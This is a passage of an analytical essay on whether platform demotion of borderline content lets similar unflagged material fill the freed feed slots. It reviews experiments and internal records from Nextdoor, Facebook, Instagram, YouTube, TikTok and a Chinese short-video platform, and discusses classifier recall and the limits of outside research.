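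Members with the filter wrote as many offensive posts and comments as members without it. This result is weak evidence on whether authors adapt to demotion, because Nextdoor randomised readers rather than authors. A post that scored 0.75 lost the readers who had the filter, whichever group its author was in, so authors in both groups had the same reason to tone down or disguise their posts.

Grüning and Katsaros also describe an earlier study of Facebook comments. When Facebook removed a comment and notified its author, the author became less likely to write similar ones, but hiding a comment without notice had no significant effect. Authors may not adapt to a demotion they don't know about. If so, the European Union's requirement that large platforms tell authors about demotions could lead more of them to adapt, either by writing milder posts or by disguising borderline ones better.

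### Changing feeds from inside the browser

Researchers can also run experiments without a platform's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, describes a browser extension that captures the feed a platform sends, changes it, and displays the result. Researchers have both versions, so they can identify exactly which posts moved up. The platform applies its own demotions before sending the feed, so the extension tests the effect of additional demotion.

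In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used an extension to hide toxic material on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The experiment involved 742 users, according to a 2025 ProMarket article by one of the researchers, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*. In a 2023 draft, the researchers reported that their software classified 6.6% of the content displayed to users as toxic.

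When their feeds showed less toxic content, people spent less time on the sites, saw fewer advertisements, and wrote less toxic content themselves. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxicity triggers curiosity, which may help explain why people stayed longer when they could see toxic content.

The drop in time spent suggests, indirectly, that many of the replacement posts were milder or at least less gripping. If they had been just as provocative but worded so that the classifier missed them, people should have stayed about as long as before. But watch time rose slightly when YouTube demoted tabloid content, so the effect probably depends on what the platform demotes and what else it has to offer.

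The change in people's own writing matters because, if people who read fewer insults also write fewer, demoting toxic content for everyone would reduce every kind of it, including the kind that classifiers miss. The Nextdoor trial found no such change in writing, but it removed far less toxic content. The toxic share of what people saw was about a hundred times as large in the browser experiment as in the Nextdoor trial, although the two studies may have used different thresholds for toxicity.

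An average effect can also hide opposite changes in different people's feeds. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) found that its treatment lowered the toxic share of posts viewed by people who had previously seen the most toxic content and raised it for those who had seen the least. A study of replacement should therefore report results separately for people with different viewing histories.

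Other experiments have moved posts down instead of hiding them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X in which an extension lowered the rank of posts hostile to political opponents. Affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one, fell by about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). This shows that reranking can affect attitudes, but not whether the posts that moved up were friendly, unrelated to politics or hostile in a subtler way.

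Stray and colleagues ran a longer and larger experiment from September 2024 to February 2025. They changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, using five ranking methods and a control group. One method scored each post for constructive qualities such as compassion and reasoning, then subtracted a score for negative ones such as insults and moral outrage. This method had no cutoff that a post could stay just below, and it scored posts the same way whether they moved up or down.

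This method reduced affective polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant amount. A version that promoted constructive posts without penalising negative ones had no significant effect. But the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty caused the reduction.

Stray and colleagues collected 196 million posts and comments that participants saw. They plan to report the average toxicity of those posts in a companion study, which could come closer to measuring replacement than any of the work above. Ideally, people or a different classifier would rate the posts, since the software that ranked the feeds would miss the same toxicity again.

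Two of the other methods chose which posts to add. One inserted news from 95 credible outlets, and the other replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Participants in both groups reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations. The method that only reordered posts caused no significant decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that the added posts may have displaced ones participants valued, since the additions came from accounts they didn't follow. A platform that replaces demoted posts with worthwhile content might therefore displease some of its users.

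### When the recommender learns from the change

A platform, unlike an extension, can change the ranking itself and let its recommender learn from how people respond. For a week in spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms did this to get people to go to bed, promoting clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 randomly chosen users who were eligible for the promotion with 100,000 who weren't.

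The platform added a small constant to the ranking scores of the sleep reminders for eligible users between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so it changed at most one recommendation per user, on a platform that shows the average user about 400 videos a day. About 18% of eligible users received a reminder during the campaign, compared with 2% of other users.

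The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect, raising late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. After the boost ended, overall use was still 0.8% to 1.0% higher in each of the next six weeks, and late-night use was 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed them any, so it received few signals that could correct the mistake, and small signals weren't enough to change its recommendations. The boost showed these people a celebrity clip, and some responded well. These responses led the recommender to show them more celebrity videos and related material, and continued to influence its recommendations after the campaign and its boost ended.

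Two results fit this account. Users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. behaved the same in both groups, as expected. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the boost didn't apply to, also stayed the same, so people hadn't become fonder of the platform in general.

Luo and colleagues also measured the share of recommended videos in 38 categories and found changes that continued for eight weeks after the campaign. Games, anime and sports gained share, while books, cars and current affairs lost it. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign tended to gain the most.

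To check whether the clips had just advertised celebrities, Luo and colleagues looked at how often people watched a video once the platform had recommended it. That rate rose in almost every category, with no clear tendency to rise more in celebrity-related ones. So although the platform's choices had shifted toward celebrity-related categories, viewers had become more willing to watch its recommendations in general. This favours relearning over advertising, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule advertising out.

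These results call for some caution. Games gained more than celebrity entertainment, both during the campaign (3.9% against 1.5%) and in the eight weeks after it (3.9% against 0.6%). These are relative changes, so the share of recommendations that were games rose only from about 3.9% to 4.1%. Time of day might explain part of the pattern. The recommender takes the hour into account, so if people stayed up later and the platform recommends more games at night, the overall mix would shift even if its estimates of users' tastes had not changed.

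The researchers also expected the largest effect among people who had previously been shown a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough that they could be due to chance. Finally, if the reminder clips caused the whole increase, late-night use must have nearly doubled among people who were shown one because of the boost, which is a large effect to attribute to a single clip of under 30 seconds.

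Luo and colleagues' experiment boosted harmless videos and showed that a recommender can relearn from a small intervention. It did not test whether demoting borderline content backfires. They suggest that future research test the demotion of harmful content.

Researchers testing demotion would need to track feeds for weeks after the change, because retraining could raise or lower the replacement share σ. They would also need to allow for leakage between groups, because when a recommender is trained on everyone's behaviour, one group's behaviour affects the other's recommendations. Luo and colleagues expect that this leakage made their own estimates too low.

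### Telling the recommender to stop

Viewers can also try to influence their recommendations directly, with buttons such as "Not interested". Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested these controls in August 2022 with 140 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right. It then made 40 attempts to remove that topic from its recommendations, using the same method each time.

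| Method | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | +32% |
| Watch neutral news | −38% |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% |
| Click "Not interested" | −88% |

The button for blocking channels is the most similar to demotion, because it suppresses particular sources without changing the viewer's history. After it was used, blocked channels supplied at most 2% of homepage recommendations on any topic. Other channels on the same topic still supplied between 16% and 24%, compared with at most 10% after 40 clicks on "Not interested".

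Liu and colleagues came close to measuring replacement, but for topics rather than borderline content. Their results suggest that a recommender keeps showing similar videos when only the sources are suppressed, and mostly stops when it revises its estimate of what the viewer wants. A general demotion lowers the scores of flagged videos but gives the recommender no signal that the viewer has lost interest in the subject.

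The figures don't show that the other channels gained from the blocking. Some of their videos would have been on the homepage anyway, and the researchers didn't count recommendations from those channels before the blocking started. The samples are small, with five accounts for each combination of topic and method and ten homepage recommendations recorded per account, so 16% represents eight videos. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations shown beside videos.

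Real users may get different results. In a 2022 Mozilla study that Liu and colleagues summarise, Ricks and McCrosky gave volunteers a browser extension with a button to stop unwanted recommendations. The extension then pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random, and "Don't recommend channel" worked best. The volunteers could reject videos on any subject and used YouTube as they liked, so their results are more realistic but harder to interpret.

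These controls can't replace a demotion policy. About 44% of the American YouTube users whom Liu and colleagues surveyed didn't know the "Not interested" button existed, and people who enjoy borderline videos have no reason to click it.

### Choosing the replacement

In the experiments so far, the platform's ranker mostly determined what filled the gaps. De Toni and colleagues tried to control what comes next in a Kuaishou study that compared dropping unwanted videos with replacing them. They used past viewing data rather than live users, so they could estimate which videos people would have rejected but not how anyone would have reacted to the new feed.

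Their method comes with a mathematical guarantee. A platform first chooses α, the largest share of unwanted videos it will accept. It then tries different cutoff scores on past records that it has set aside for the purpose. For each cutoff λ, it calculates R(λ), the average share of recommended videos that users rejected. With n records, it chooses the lowest cutoff that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

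The added term is a safety margin that shrinks as the number of records grows. With 1,000 records and a limit of 1%, the rejected share in the past data must be at most about 0.9%. The expected share for new users will then be at most 1% with any ranker, as long as the new users behave like those in the records.

The guarantee covers only the average, so some people will still see more unwanted videos than the limit. It also doesn't cover how good the remaining recommendations are. The system had to drop or replace the entire list to remove every unwanted video.

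People who often reject videos have a disproportionate influence on the cutoff. Of the users who rejected anything during the month, 60% rejected at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw. The system filtered these people's feeds more than necessary because it used the same cutoff for everyone. The shared cutoff also leaves the system open to abuse. A follow-up study, *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026), found that a coordinated 1% of users could lower the quality of other people's rankings by up to 20%, although they couldn't use the method to suppress a particular group of videos.

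The guarantee also covers only videos that viewers reject, not borderline videos they enjoy. A rejected video is not necessarily harmful, either. Platforms usually have separate buttons for "I don't want this" and "this breaks the rules", and people may press the first because a video is dull.

A language model can assess content directly, without waiting for viewers to complain. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) had models compare every pair of items in lists of 20. For each pair, the model marked one item as more harmful, or neither. An item received a point each time it was marked, and the items with the most points went to the bottom of the list.

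The model solves part of the replacement problem because it compares each item that might move up with everything else on the list. An ordinary classifier with a cutoff treats a post just below the cutoff as harmless, but this model could still rank that post below most others and keep it near the bottom.

Oak and colleagues built their lists from labelled YouTube videos and scored the order from 0 (all the harmful videos first) to 1 (all of them last). A model given a written definition of harm raised the score from about 0.49 to 0.74 when half the videos were harmful, and from about 0.87 to 0.95 when a tenth were. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best model in the study, did better on these videos than Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool. The smaller Llama 2 did worse than OpenAI's tool.

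Those models are now several generations old and judged only text, so current models that can also process the video would probably do better. The amount of computation may be a greater obstacle. A list of 20 items contains 190 pairs, and Oak and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, for 380 comparisons per list. A large platform could reduce the computation by scoring each post once and reusing the score, but it would then lose the direct comparisons.

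Reordering also can't change which videos are in a list. In the earlier invented example of a borderline enthusiast's feed, only 30% of the content was harmless. A perfect ranker could put six harmless videos at the top of a list of 20, but anyone who kept scrolling would reach the other 14. To increase the share of harmless videos, the platform would have to bring in candidates from outside the list. And if the language model misses the same insinuations as the classifier, those videos will move up too.

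## How much borderline material classifiers miss

Similar content can take the place of demoted content only if the classifier misses some of it. How much classifiers miss is hard to determine because no large platform appears to have published the recall of a classifier it uses to demote borderline content. The closest public figure comes from an internal Meta study of teenagers on Instagram. Reuters revealed the study in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens* reprints the full report.

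### What teenagers saw on Instagram

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled the posts these teenagers saw over three months. They looked for "eating disorder adjacent" content, such as posts that prominently showed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating. Instagram allowed these posts, although parents, teenagers and outside experts had told Meta that they could be harmful.

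Among 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, such posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers. A wider set of sensitive content, including risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

The 223 people were about a fifth of the sample. If everyone saw the same number of posts, this group saw about 43% of all the eating-disorder-adjacent content. That is close to the invented example of a personalised feed, in which a fifth of viewers saw half of the unflagged borderline content.

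Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content. But Meta had built those tools to find posts that break its rules, and these posts didn't. The researchers called the result "not necessarily surprising", because the company had only recently started work on an algorithm to detect this kind of material. The figure doesn't measure how well a classifier trained to find such material would do.

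The figure may also understate how well Meta's existing tools worked. If the researchers calculated it from the posts that teenagers saw, as seems likely, they left out anything the tools had already kept out of feeds. Suppose people upload 1,000 sensitive posts and the tools block 500 before anyone sees them. If the tools can detect only 1.5% of the other 500, their recall is 1.5% among the posts people saw but about 51% among all those uploaded.

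The researchers also couldn't establish whether Instagram made some teenagers feel worse or teenagers who already felt bad sought these posts out. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust and said that much of what people consume on social media comes from the feed rather than from search. The published results don't show that demotion caused teenagers to see more of these posts.

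Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research proved the company was committed to understanding young people's experiences. He also said that Meta had halved the age-restricted content it showed to teenagers on Instagram since July 2025. The company announced that it would try to match the standards of PG-13 films. In 2026, it extended its 13+ settings worldwide, according to PPC Land's *Meta's 13+ content shield goes global*.

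The halving is hard to interpret for the same reason as YouTube's 70%, since Meta may have counted only posts that its software recognised as age-restricted. The count would then leave out any posts the software missed. *Scary Feeds*, a report by the campaign group Accountable Tech, tested five of Instagram's Teen Accounts in spring 2025, before the July change, with the default controls on sensitive content switched on. Instagram recommended body-image and disordered-eating content to four of them. Five accounts are too few to estimate a rate, and the group may define such content more broadly than Meta does.

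### Replacement is largest at middling recall

A classifier with a recall of 1.5% would miss almost all borderline content, but demoting the little it flagged would also free very few places for similar content to fill. The table applies the proportional-refilling formula to a feed in which 27% of posts are sensitive, the figure for the 223 teenagers. This assumes that the platform demotes everything the classifier flags and that every flag is correct. Recall is measured by exposure rather than by number of posts, and the other columns are in percentage points of the feed.

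| Recall | Exposure removed | Gain for unflagged sensitive content | Total sensitive exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 26.7 |
| 50% | 13.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |
| 90% | 24.3 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

At 1.5% recall, unflagged content gains almost nothing because the platform has demoted very little. At 90% recall, demotion frees many recommendation slots, but little unflagged sensitive material remains to fill them. The gain is largest near the middle, so a platform that improves a very poor classifier should expect more replacement at first, along with a large fall in total exposure. The 98.5% miss rate is therefore evidence of a large pool of undetected material, but not of a large replacement effect.

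### Meta's records in court

Lawsuits have made more of Meta's internal records public. School districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube quote many of them in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The districts chose the quotations to support their case, and some are single lines from chats or slides. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* that Meta rejected similar claims by four states at a trial that began in August 2026, and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety.

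One set of exhibits concerns a classifier that Meta staff worked on but Instagram didn't adopt. It was meant to identify posts likely to make people compare their appearance unfavourably with others', so that Instagram could avoid recommending them to teenagers at high risk. For a tenth of teenagers, such posts made up 57% of the recommendations in Explore, Instagram's page of suggested posts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, did not approve the project, according to a former employee's testimony. The data scientist and data engineer working on it then left. Content can therefore go unflagged because a company decides not to use a classifier, as well as because a classifier makes mistakes.

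If the 57% came from the classifier's own scores, demoting all of those posts would have freed more than half the places in these teenagers' recommendations. Suppose a quarter of the other 43% was similar material that scored too low to be flagged. If the freed places were filled in the same proportions as the remaining posts, this unflagged material would have more than doubled, from about 11% to 25% of recommendations, while flagged and unflagged material together would have fallen from about 68% to 25%.

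According to an internal slide that the districts also quote, ranking models increase "the prevalence of non-recommendable content", meaning content that Meta doesn't want to recommend. If that is right, Meta's ranker favours such material over harmless posts, and σ should be higher than proportional refilling implies. The slide is evidence for the direction of the effect, but the quoted line doesn't include its size.

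According to another document, Instagram lacks "classifiers to detect and take action on problematic aggregated content". A former Meta safety official agreed in testimony that a page of dieting tips recommended to a teenage girl would break no rule but could "definitely" create a problem. Meta's ranker scores each post separately, regardless of sequence. If Instagram demotes one dieting post and another takes its place, a classifier that judges posts one at a time may correctly rate the replacement harmless, so the page could stay much the same even with perfect recall.

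A limit on repetition would address this more directly. PPC Land reports that Meta is testing a cap on how many posts of one type a teenager sees in a session, with nutrition, weightlifting and ways of coping with anxiety as examples. Once a teenager reaches the cap, the next post must be on another subject. The cap applies whether or not the classifier would have flagged the posts, so it should lower σ if the software recognises their subject.

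None of the exhibits described here gives a borderline classifier's recall or the result of a demotion test. A 2024 report by the D.C. Office of the Attorney General may also have this information. It includes redacted versions of about twenty internal Meta studies on vaccine content, which the office obtained by subpoena. Most had not been public before.

### Miss rates at TikTok

TikTok's internal records include miss rates, but for content that breaks its rules rather than borderline content. The records became public in 2024, when a faulty redaction exposed parts of a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general, and the court later resealed them. According to RTÉ's *Internal TikTok documents reveal moderation failures and concerns*, TikTok failed to moderate or remove 33.33% of content in which people sexually solicited minors, 39.13% of content showing physical abuse of minors, and 100% of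 content in another category.

The samples may have been very small. Nine misses out of 23 would give a rate of 39.13%, and one out of three would give 33.33%. TikTok said the states' complaint took outdated documents out of context. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't measure how TikTok's software handles borderline material, which might be harder to recognise because it resembles what the rules allow.

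The filing also describes an internal study of videos about suicide and self-harm. Those that passed two stages of moderation averaged 75,370 views before TikTok identified and removed them. TikTok replied that 99% of the content it removes has fewer than 10,000 views when removed. These figures can both be true, because TikTok's covers everything it removes, while the study covered only videos that had passed both stages. If the videos a platform misses get more views than the ones it catches, the classifier's recall will be higher when calculated by counting videos than by counting views.

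TikTok demotes some videos about unhealthy eating and weight loss by labelling them "not recommended", which keeps them out of feeds but leaves them in search. RTÉ didn't report what appeared in their place. TikTok also tries to "disperse" content by showing people a wider range of subjects, which should make similar replacements less likely. But according to the filing, the experts TikTok consulted unanimously preferred giving users more control and helping them find other content that interests them.

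### Views multiplied by effect

The harm done by unflagged content depends on how many people see it and how much each view affects them. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated both for links about COVID-19 vaccines. In experiments with a total of 18,725 people, they tested how headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories changed participants' intention to get vaccinated. They then used machine learning and ratings from another group of people to predict the effects of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook from January to March 2021, when it had about 233 million US users.

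Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than unflagged stories implying that vaccines were harmful. But the flagged links received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. The unflagged stories received hundreds of millions, and more than 50 million people saw one *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination.

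The total effect per user is the average views per user multiplied by the effect of each view. For flagged links, 8.7 million views among 233 million users is 0.037 views per user. The total effect was a fall of 0.05 percentage points in vaccination intentions, which implies a fall of about 1.3 points per view, close to the 1.5 points the researchers found for false claims in their experiments.

Unflagged sceptical stories lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, compared with 0.05 for flagged stories. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 45.6, which matches the published ratio of 46. Because 0.05 is rounded, the two figures alone would fit any ratio from about 41 to 51. The view counts are also consistent with the published ratio. Unflagged stories had less effect per view than flagged ones, so they needed more than 46 times as many views, or at least 400 million, to have 46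 times the total effect.

Multiplying in this way assumes that a tenth discouraging story affects a reader as much as the first. If later stories have less effect, the ratio is probably too high, because people saw far more of the unflagged stories. The estimates are also based on what people said they intended to do after reading headlines in a survey. They cover only links, so they leave out photos, videos and text posts without links.

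Total harm would rise only if replacements were more harmful per view than the demoted content, and here unflagged links were less harmful on average. Even if σ were 1, replacing a flagged link with a typical unflagged one would reduce the harm. The ratio of 46 compares everything people saw of each kind, and nearly all of the difference comes from the number of views, so it doesn't measure the relative harm of a replacement. Demotion could still increase total harm if the particular stories that moved up were much more persuasive than average, which these totals can't rule out.

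Replacement also cannot explain much of the unflagged stories' reach. Facebook was already reducing the distribution of links that fact-checkers had rated false, so the 8.7 million views are what remained after demotion. If demotion had halved those links' views, roughly in line with the fall in engagement that Vincent and colleagues estimated for demoted websites, it would have freed another 8.7 million views. Even if all of these had gone to unflagged sceptical stories, they would make up only about 2% of the 400 million. Replacement could account for a large part of that total only if demotion had been far more effective.

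Most of these stories may not be classifier errors either. The *Chicago Tribune* article was accurate, so fact-checkers had no reason to flag it. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the best predictor of a story's negative effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. A classifier trained to find false statements would miss much of that material even if it worked perfectly. Allen suggested that platforms prioritize reviewing content from the accounts with the most followers, which would at least cover the posts most people see.

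### Language models as classifiers

An ordinary classifier needs many labelled examples to recognise a new kind of content, so it tends to miss what people have only recently started posting. A language model can work from a written definition or a few examples. This could have helped with the Instagram posts, which Meta's researchers could describe and sort by hand before the company had a working classifier for them.

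As with the 98.5% figure, the language models' lead over Perspective in the tests by Oak and colleagues partly reflects what the older tool was built to find. Perspective rates toxicity, but the six categories of harm in the YouTube videos included clickbait and misleading information. The researchers also tested comments labelled for toxicity and posts labelled for hate speech, which make for a fairer comparison.

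Some of their figures should be treated with caution because they don't match the random starting order the researchers describe. When a tenth of the videos were harmful, about 90% of the first five should have been harmless before any reordering. They reported 70.5%, rising to 90.5% after a language model reordered the list with the help of examples. When half the videos were harmful, they reported a starting figure of 74.8%, but a random order would give about 50%. Their separate score for the order of the whole list doesn't have this problem, and it shows an improvement.

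Oak and colleagues measured the order of short lists, so their results don't show what recall would be on a real feed. A platform could measure that by repeating Meta's hand-sorted sample and having a current model classify the same posts, along with enough harmless ones to measure precision. A good model would probably recognise that the *Chicago Tribune* headline makes vaccination sound dangerous, but the platform would still have to decide whether to demote an accurate news story.

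## Why outsiders cannot see what replaced a demoted post

Outsiders can, at best, see a feed after the platform has applied any demotions. They would need five kinds of information to calculate the replacement share σ, and platforms keep most of it private.

| What a test needs | Who has it | What outsiders use instead | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which posts the platform flagged, and when | The platform, and sometimes the author | Lists of channels, or their own classifiers | Demoted posts and their replacements end up in one group |
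| How far each post was demoted | The platform | A guess, often that it vanished | σ is too low if fewer places came free |
| Who would have seen it | The platform | Logged-out browsers, automated accounts, volunteers | σ is too low if the keenest viewers are missing |
| What those people saw instead | The platform, and in part the viewers | Recommendations collected from outside | Nobody can tell whose places the new posts took |
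| A separate standard for judging replacements | Anyone willing to write one | Sometimes the platform's own flags | Unflagged replacements count as harmless |

Suppose researchers follow ten conspiracy channels, unaware that the platform has demoted five of them. Recommendations of those five fall from a combined 100 a day to 50. The other five fill some of the freed places and rise from 100 to 130. The true σ is 30/50, or 0.6. But the researchers see only that the group's total fell from 200 to 180, so they report a 10% decline and no replacement.

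Guessing the strength of a demotion causes a different error. If flagged content falls from 8% of recommendations to 2.4% and unflagged borderline content rises from 12% to 13.4%, the unflagged content has gained 1.4 of the 5.6 freed points, so σ is 0.25. Researchers who assumed that all the flagged content disappeared would divide 1.4 by 8 and get 0.18.

Recording volunteers' feeds with a browser extension doesn't solve the problem either, because the recording contains no trace of the missing posts.

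### An experiment that counted known offenders

Judging replacements by the platform's own flags is the most serious mistake, because it makes replacement by similar, unflagged content impossible to detect. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an experiment from the 2020 US election. Meta and academic researchers showed consenting users less content in their feeds from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70%, with no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs.

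The data scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu examined the experiment's method in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice, and everything else counted as trustworthy. The experiment would still have recorded a 70% fall if an unflagged page had filled every freed place with the same claims.

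There is no evidence that this happened. The study's abstract gives the fall in exposure to known offenders and doesn't mention what took their place. But the answer affects how to read the main result. If σ was close to 1, both groups saw about as much misleading content as each other, and nobody should expect their beliefs to differ. If σ was close to 0, the experiment is better evidence that such posts do little to change minds in three months. (The small dose is another possible explanation, since the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day.)

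The experiment produced plenty of replacement posts to study. At three posts a day for three months, the altered feed freed about 270 places per person. Nearly 16,000 people took part and half of them had the altered feed, so the experiment may have freed around two million places. Raters could have judged a few thousand of the posts that filled them.

Researchers would have needed to choose the viewers carefully, because exposure was very uneven. According to Rizoiu, nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources went to 23% of American Facebook accounts, about 13 times as much per account as everyone else received. For the most exposed 2.5% of accounts, these sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content seen from pages and groups. If the volunteers resembled other users, only about 200 of those with altered feeds belonged to this most exposed group, which is the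 most likely to see similar replacements.

### Rules without dates or thresholds

To compare recommendations before and after a demotion, researchers need to know when it began. Suppose a demotion cuts a channel's recommendations from 100 a day to 40, but starts 30 days later than the researchers think. Over their 60-day "after" period, the channel would average 70 recommendations a day, so they would report half the true fall. They would underestimate any gain for replacement content in the same way.

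YouTube's demotion of unoriginal short videos shows how little a platform may disclose. *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes YouTube's announcement of 1 October 2026 that it would reduce the reach of clips re-uploaded from other creators "without adding anything of your own". Channels that mainly re-upload clips "will likely see less distribution".

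As Rijo points out, YouTube gave no start date for the new ranking. It also didn't say what share of a channel's videos would have to be copies, over what period it would count them, or how much editing makes a copy original. Instagram's rule on unoriginal content is more specific. An account becomes eligible for recommendation again once most of its posts over a rolling 30 days are original, and its owner can check its standing in the app.

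A creator whose Shorts lose viewers in November can't tell whether YouTube has demoted the channel or the clips have become less popular. Researchers can't tell either, so they can't sort channels into demoted and undemoted groups. Because the rule targets channels that *mainly* re-upload, a copied clip from a channel that only occasionally re-uploads could also replace an identical clip from a demoted channel.

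Personalised demotion makes the replacement harder to study from outside. Meta now demotes some borderline content only for people who seem not to want it, so two users can be subject to different rules on the same day. An outside study that averages across users combines results from these different rules in unknown proportions.

### The dispute over the 2020 comparison feed

Even an experiment inside the platform can give misleading results if the ranking changes while it is running. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared consenting Facebook users whose feeds showed the newest posts first with others who kept Facebook's usual ranking. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed.

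Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the study's comparison feed was not the usual one. Around the November 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures, several of which aimed to make untrustworthy news less visible. The study didn't report these measures. Using a separate Meta dataset of links, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

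A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59, an advantage of 41%. If the emergency measures lowered the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 78 without them, and the advantage would have been 22%. But the measures covered only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days, so the adjusted figure is about 68 and the advantage 32%.

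On these numbers, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin than the study found. The calculation assumes that the emergency measures didn't affect the chronological feed. It also combines two definitions of untrustworthy content. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with two or more reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

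Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the measures. The study's researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking in use at the time, and agreed that readers shouldn't apply the result to other periods. They stood by their overall conclusions and noted that the original paper had warned about changes to the algorithm. Courthouse News reports both replies in *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. In a *Wall Street Journal* extract posted on Slashdot as *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Thorp said no correction was warranted but that people citing the paper should know of the concerns.

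Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as its independent observer, gave a more mixed account. He told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. He called the arrangement "independence by permission", whereas Meta had stressed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside academics had full independence and took no money from the company.

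The defence is fair for the study's own question, but replacement is harder to study this way because σ depends on what people would have seen without the demotion. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues ran their experiment in the same months, so they measured the effect of extra filtering on a feed that Meta was already filtering. The posts that were easiest to identify may already have been missing from both groups' feeds.

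Academics register their plans before an experiment so that they can't adjust them afterwards, but platforms don't register theirs. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of Meta's 63 emergency measures. A company could even improve its ranking while it knows that researchers are watching. Nobody has shown that Meta did this, and a violent dispute over an election result was reason enough for emergency measures. A public, dated list of ranking changes would remove the suspicion and help everyone doing before-and-after studies.

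### Reasons for secrecy

Platforms say people would game their rules if the rules were public. This worry is reasonable for thresholds. In the model of creators described earlier, posts cluster just within the threshold because everyone knows where it is.

The same worry hardly applies to results. If YouTube announced that unflagged borderline videos had taken a quarter of the places freed by demotion, creators wouldn't learn how to get a video past the classifier. A breakdown by narrow topic would be riskier, since it would reveal which subjects the classifier handles badly. YouTube could avoid that by publishing results for broad categories after a delay. Secrecy also doesn't stop determined evaders, who can upload several versions of a clip and see which ones find an audience.

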